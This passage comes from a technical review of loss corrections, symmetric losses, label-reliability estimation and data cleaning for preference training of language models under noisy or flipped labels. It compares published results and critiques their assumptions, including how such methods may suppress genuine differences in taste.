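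They also did not test the model on chatbot comparisons, where there may be too few votes for it to work well. With four annotators per pair, as in MultiPref, a group that makes up 20% of the annotators would cast no votes on about 41% of the pairs.

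## Training methods meant to withstand noisy labels

Most preference data sets have one label per comparison, and many do not record who gave it. A developer with such data cannot count votes or compare annotators, but can still change the training loss or remove doubtful pairs. Both methods depend on an assumption about which labels are likely to be wrong.

### Smoothing a label or correcting it

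In DPO, let $u=\beta[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]$ be the reward gap that the policy implies between the labelled winner and the loser. The loss for the pair is $\ell(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$. If a developer believes that random flips have reversed a share $e$ of the labels, there are two simple ways to adjust this loss:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}}(u)=(1-e)\,\ell(u)+e\,\ell(-u)$$

$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(u)=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(u)-e\,\ell(-u)}{1-2e}$$

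Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It applies label smoothing, an old technique from image classification. With an assumed label error rate of $e=0.2$, every label becomes a soft label of 0.8. Unlike a soft label based on several annotators' choices, this one is the same for every pair, so it doesn't show which pairs annotators disagree on.

Robust DPO (rDPO) is the corrected loss that Chowdhury and colleagues analysed. It subtracts the second term instead of adding it. To see why, let $u$ now be the gap in favour of the right answer. A correct label, which has probability $1-e$, produces the loss $L_{\text{rDPO}}(u)$. A flipped label has probability $e$ and produces $L_{\text{rDPO}}(-u)$. The average is

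$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)\ell(u)-e\,\ell(-u)\big]+e\big[(1-e)\ell(-u)-e\,\ell(u)\big]}{1-2e}=\frac{(1-e)^2-e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell(u)=\ell(u)$$

The terms in $\ell(-u)$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2-e^2$ equals $1-2e$, so the average loss is the same as it would be with correct labels. In statistical terms, this makes rDPO unbiased.

The two losses have opposite effects on a single pair. In an earlier example, annotators prefer answer A with probability 0.9, and flipping 20% of the labels reduces A's share to 0.74. The table shows the total weight each loss puts on the two answers in this case, and the reward gap that best fits those weights.

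| Loss | Weight on A | Weight on B | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

rDPO recovers the true gap of 2.2, while cDPO ends up further from it than ordinary DPO does. On average, cDPO has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the labels.

cDPO limits the influence of any one label. If a pair has a single label, DPO keeps widening the gap throughout training, but cDPO stops at 1.39, the log-odds of 0.8. This may help when a model would otherwise memorise wrong labels.

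In DPO, the gradient of a label's loss with respect to $u$ has magnitude $1-\sigma(u)$, which fades to zero as the model comes to agree with the label. rDPO adds $e/(1-2e)$ to this magnitude, or 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%, so the gradient never fades to zero. The added terms cancel across many labels for similar pairs, but a model that can treat each pair separately can lower the loss without limit.

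rDPO is also sensitive to the flip rate. If the developer assumes 20% and the true rate is 10%, 82% of the labels favour A. The weights become 1.03 and −0.03, and no finite gap is large enough.

### Symmetric losses

Another approach avoids having to know the flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(u)+\ell(-u)$ is a constant $K$. Under random flips, the average loss is then

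$$(1-e)\,\ell(u)+e\,\ell(-u)=(1-2e)\,\ell(u)+eK$$

If $\ell(u)+\ell(-u)$ is constant, flipped labels only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same model still has the lowest loss. DPO's loss doesn't meet this condition because the sum grows with the size of the gap, $u$. The sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-u)$, meets it, as does the ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as $u$ goes from −1 to 1.

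The sigmoid loss also gives less weight than DPO to labels that the model strongly contradicts. If the policy favours the labelled loser by a gap of 3, the label's gradient has a magnitude of 0.95 under DPO and 0.05 under the sigmoid loss. A wrong click on an easy pair therefore does little damage, but the model also learns little from a correct label when it is badly wrong.

Symmetric losses discard the information in split votes. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, whether 74% or 60% of labels favour answer A. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the best model ranks answers correctly, but note that a symmetric loss cannot recover the size of the reward gaps. Their proof assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the content of the pair.

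In an experiment with handwritten digits, a model trained with the ramp loss was 70.8% accurate with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 58.3% for a model trained with the standard loss. The ramp loss also gave slightly better accuracy with no added flips.

### Estimating whether each label is right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt the expectation-maximisation method of Dawid and Skene to the training of language models. In place of other annotators' votes, their method uses the language model's own current preferences. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability $p$ of being better, and the annotator is right with probability $\eta$, the probability that the label is right is

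$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training uses $w$ as a soft label for that pair. After each batch, the method moves its estimate of the annotator's reliability, $\eta$, a tenth of the way towards the average $w$ of that annotator's labels. If the data does not identify annotators, the method treats all labels as coming from one person. The table shows the effect for an annotator with a reliability of 0.9.

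| Model's probability for the labelled winner | Estimated chance that the label is right | Push from DPO | Push from RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

As long as $\eta$ is above one half, $w$ is higher than $p$, so even when a label is probably wrong, each update still moves the model towards it, though much less than DPO would. Cao and colleagues describe training as moving towards the opposite answer in such cases, which is not quite what the formula does.

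RE-PO in effect maximises the probability of the recorded labels under the random-flip model, $(1-e)\,\sigma(u)+e\,\sigma(-u)$, where $e=1-\eta$. Crowd-BT and two other recent methods use the same formula, and the two recent methods differ mainly in how they set the flip rate. Unbiased DPO (UDPO), from *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses one rate that the developer tunes. Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from *When Human Preferences Flip*, predicts a separate rate for each pair from features such as the length of the answers. With the right flip rate, RE-PO, UDPO and FA-DPO would all recover the gap of 2.2 in the example, and none of them would keep pushing the gap wider indefinitely, as rDPO does.

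Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with four training methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using answers to prompts from UltraFeedback. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7 points. It also beat label smoothing in six of the eight.

The 7-point gain for DPO on Mistral came with an initial reliability of 0.9 and an update rate of 0.1. Seven other settings gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points, so a developer who cannot tune the method should expect a smaller gain.

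### Comparisons on the same noisy data

Nishimori and colleagues trained the same model on the same flipped labels with several losses. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true rate of added flips. The table shows win rates with 40% of labels flipped and their standard deviations over ten random seeds.

| Loss | Anthropic | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79.6% ± 1.1 | 55.5% ± 1.5 |
| cDPO | 79.7% ± 1.5 | 54.4% ± 1.1 |
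| rDPO | 79.7% ± 1.5 | 55.2% ± 1.3 |
| Ramp | 79.7% ± 1.6 | 59.5% ± 1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 82.1% ± 1.4 | 60.7% ± 1.3 |

On Anthropic's data, only the sigmoid loss did noticeably better than DPO, by 2.5 points. The seeds varied only the sampling of answers, so a second training run might change a difference of this size. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss had a larger advantage of 5.2 points, but it was already 3 points ahead there with no added flips.

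The result for rDPO is puzzling, because the theory predicts a clear difference from cDPO at a 40% flip rate. A sign error may explain it. The paper's appendix prints the rDPO loss with a plus sign where the correction needs a minus, which makes it cDPO multiplied by a constant. The appendix also swaps the two weights in cDPO, but this must be a misprint, since a model trained that way would have learned to prefer the rejected answers. If the training code contained the wrong sign for rDPO, the experiment did not test rDPO.

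Other experiments found a large difference between cDPO and rDPO. Wang and colleagues tuned each method separately and had GPT-5 compare each trained model with the model it started from. With 40% of Anthropic's labels flipped, Llama-3.2-3B had a win rate of 69.8% with DPO, 70.9% with cDPO, 84.4% with rDPO and 85.6% with UDPO. The results on Reddit summaries were similar, with win rates of 56.1% for DPO, 57.0% for cDPO, 77.3% for rDPO and 77.2% for UDPO.

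*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) compares each method directly with DPO trained on the same flipped labels. The model was Llama-2-7B, and the judge was GPT-5.1. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement over DPO.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | 30% | 40% | Anthropic, 20% flips | 30% | 40% |
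|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 39% | 38% | 43% | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| rDPO | 66% | 71% | 71% | 63% | 66% | 61% |
| Weight of $\sigma(u)$ | 72% | 77% | 68% | 73% | 75% | 60% |
| Learned weights | 74% | 76% | 75% | 72% | 80% | 62% |

cDPO lost to DPO in all six settings, as we would expect if smoothing acts like a second round of flips. rDPO won in all six.

The third row comes from a rule that multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $\sigma(u)$, the model's own probability that the label is right. If training treats this weight as a constant in each update, as Qu and colleagues do in their main method, the updates are the same as with the sigmoid loss. In that case, the row is further evidence for symmetric losses, with a much larger benefit than Nishimori and colleagues found.

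The main method trains a small network to set the weights. The method translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the language model prefers the same answer for both versions. The method was clearly better than the simple rule in only two of the six settings.

The network also became worse at detecting flipped labels as they became more common. On Reddit summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On Anthropic's data with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights hardly distinguished correct labels from flipped ones.

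Correcting the loss seems to matter less for reward models. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 20 answers. The average win rate for Llama was 75.5% with the standard loss, 75.7% with both smoothing and the rDPO correction, and 79.4% with their own loss. Picking the best answer depends only on how the answers rank, so restoring the size of the gaps between their scores should add little. Their own loss may have done better because it mostly ignores labels that the model strongly contradicts.

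### Removing close pairs

A developer can also train only on pairs whose labels are likely to be right, without changing the loss. Gao and colleagues tried this in their experiments with corrupted labels. For each pair, they calculated $\sigma(r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l))$, the gold reward model's confidence that the better answer is better, and kept only pairs above a threshold. This value depends on how far apart the two answers' gold rewards are, not on which answer the corrupted label favoured.

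Whether the filter helps depends on where the errors are. The table compares labels from an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with labels flipped at random.

| Confidence of the gold model | Wrong labels, Bradley-Terry annotator | Wrong labels, 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 20% |

The Bradley-Terry annotator makes most mistakes on close pairs, so removing those pairs leaves cleaner data. It also loses little information, since a label that is wrong 45% of the time carries almost none. Random flips, however, are equally common at every level of confidence, so removing close pairs shrinks the data set without making it cleaner.

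In the experiments, a threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but still improved the win rate on both tasks and at every noise rate when the errors were stochastic or Gaussian. It did not help against random flips. A threshold of 0.99 lowered performance for every kind of noise because too few pairs remained.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Neither reduced the harm from noise, and both made some results worse. The penalty's failure is unsurprising, because strengthening it acts like shrinking the reward gaps further.

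The filter used confidence scores from the same gold model that had defined the right answers. Developers don't have this advantage, because their confidence scores have to come from a model that makes mistakes.

### Thirteen ways to clean preference data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 practical cleaning methods on four data sets with no added noise. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version, then scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score for some of the methods.

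| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip those pairs | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
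| Keep 6,000 complex prompts, whatever their labels | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Only one of the 13 cleaning methods improved the score on all four data sets. It removed the pairs that a majority of the reward models rejected, and it also had the highest score on each data set. Across all methods and data sets, cleaning raised the score in only 22 of 52 cases.

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. Reversing a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and Yeh and Li found that many of the 50 suspect pairs they read from HelpSteer2 had poor prompts, such as a greeting alone or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products.

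On Anthropic's data, however, reversing the labels that all six models rejected worked better than removing them. This fits the earlier audit by Yeh, Tao and colleagues, in which such labels were often clear mistakes.

The last row of the table suggests that some of the benefit of cleaning is unrelated to wrong labels. Choosing prompts for their complexity, without looking at the labels, raised the score on three of the data sets, though only by 0.01 on HelpSteer2.

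The PKU-SafeRLHF results are hard to explain by label quality. Removing the pairs that all six models reject halved the score, while removing the pairs that most of them reject, a larger group that includes the first, raised it by a third. Either results vary a lot between training runs, or the reward model used for scoring is highly sensitive to something like the style of refusals.

Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned model's answer at least as good as the uncleaned model's. These figures look more favourable, but they count ties as successes, so a cleaning method that changed nothing would score above 50%.

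In tests of seven training methods other than DPO, majority removal raised the average score in 26 of 28 cases. The gains were less consistent across other base models. Yeh and Li tried four, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The score rose for all four on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only two on UltraFeedback and one on HelpSteer2, where the gain was negligible. Cleaning therefore may not improve every data set.

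### Injected flips and real labels

Researchers usually test these methods by deliberately flipping some labels, so they know which ones are wrong. The results are useful to developers only if a method that withstands such flips also improves models trained on ordinary labels. Two of the 2026 papers report results for both kinds of labels. The table shows each method's gain in win rate over DPO, in percentage points.

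| Method | Model and data | Original labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | −0.2 | +5.5 |
| FA-DPO | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | +1.7 | +51.8 |
| rDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, Anthropic | +2.6 | +14.6 |
| UDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, Anthropic | +5.4 | +15.8 |
| rDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | +13.7 | +21.2 |
| UDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | +14.1 | +21.1 |

The gains were larger with injected flips in every row, but their size did not reliably predict the gain on the original labels. FA-DPO is the extreme case. *When Human Preferences Flip* reversed labels according to features of the pair, including answer length, and FA-DPO then used length to predict which labels were wrong, so it could identify and correct the errors. Errors in ordinary data may not follow any pattern that the method is designed to detect.

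In the same paper, rDPO scored 6.6 points lower than DPO on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped. rDPO assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but the errors here were concentrated in certain pairs.

The large gains on the original Reddit labels may not come from correcting errors. IPO, which does not adjust for a flip rate, did just as well there, with a gain of 14.3 points. DPO may have trained poorly in this setting.

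rDPO did less well on ordinary labels in the cleaning benchmark. On all four uncleaned data sets, models trained with rDPO had lower average scores than models trained with DPO, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on real annotators' labels by training models on MultiPref, with a separate reliability estimate for each annotator. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. RE-PO's gains were similar or larger on UltraFeedback, where it treated all the labels as coming from one annotator, so knowing who gave each label may have contributed little.

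Even a gain on real labels does not show that a method handles disagreement well. Suppose 74% of people prefer A, the rest prefer B, and nobody has made a mistake. The correct gap is 1.05. If the assumed flip rate is 20%, rDPO and UDPO both learn a gap of 2.2, as if nine people in ten preferred A. If it is 30%, both treat the preference for A as unanimous.

Wang and colleagues prove that setting UDPO's flip rate too high does no harm, but they assume that everyone would choose the same answer if there were no errors. The sigmoid loss relies on a similar assumption in practice, since it pushes the model towards certainty in whichever answer the majority prefers. RE-PO reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns a low probability, and these will include the sincere choices of people with unusual tastes.

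Automatic judges such as GPT-5 would not show whether a training method suppresses differences in taste, because they compare overall quality and do not represent the people who disagreed. A more direct test would train a model on one vote per pair from MultiPref and check its predictions against the remaining votes. If the method corrects mistakes, predictions should improve on pairs where most labels agree, but if it also suppresses differences in taste, the model should become overconfident on pairs that divide people.
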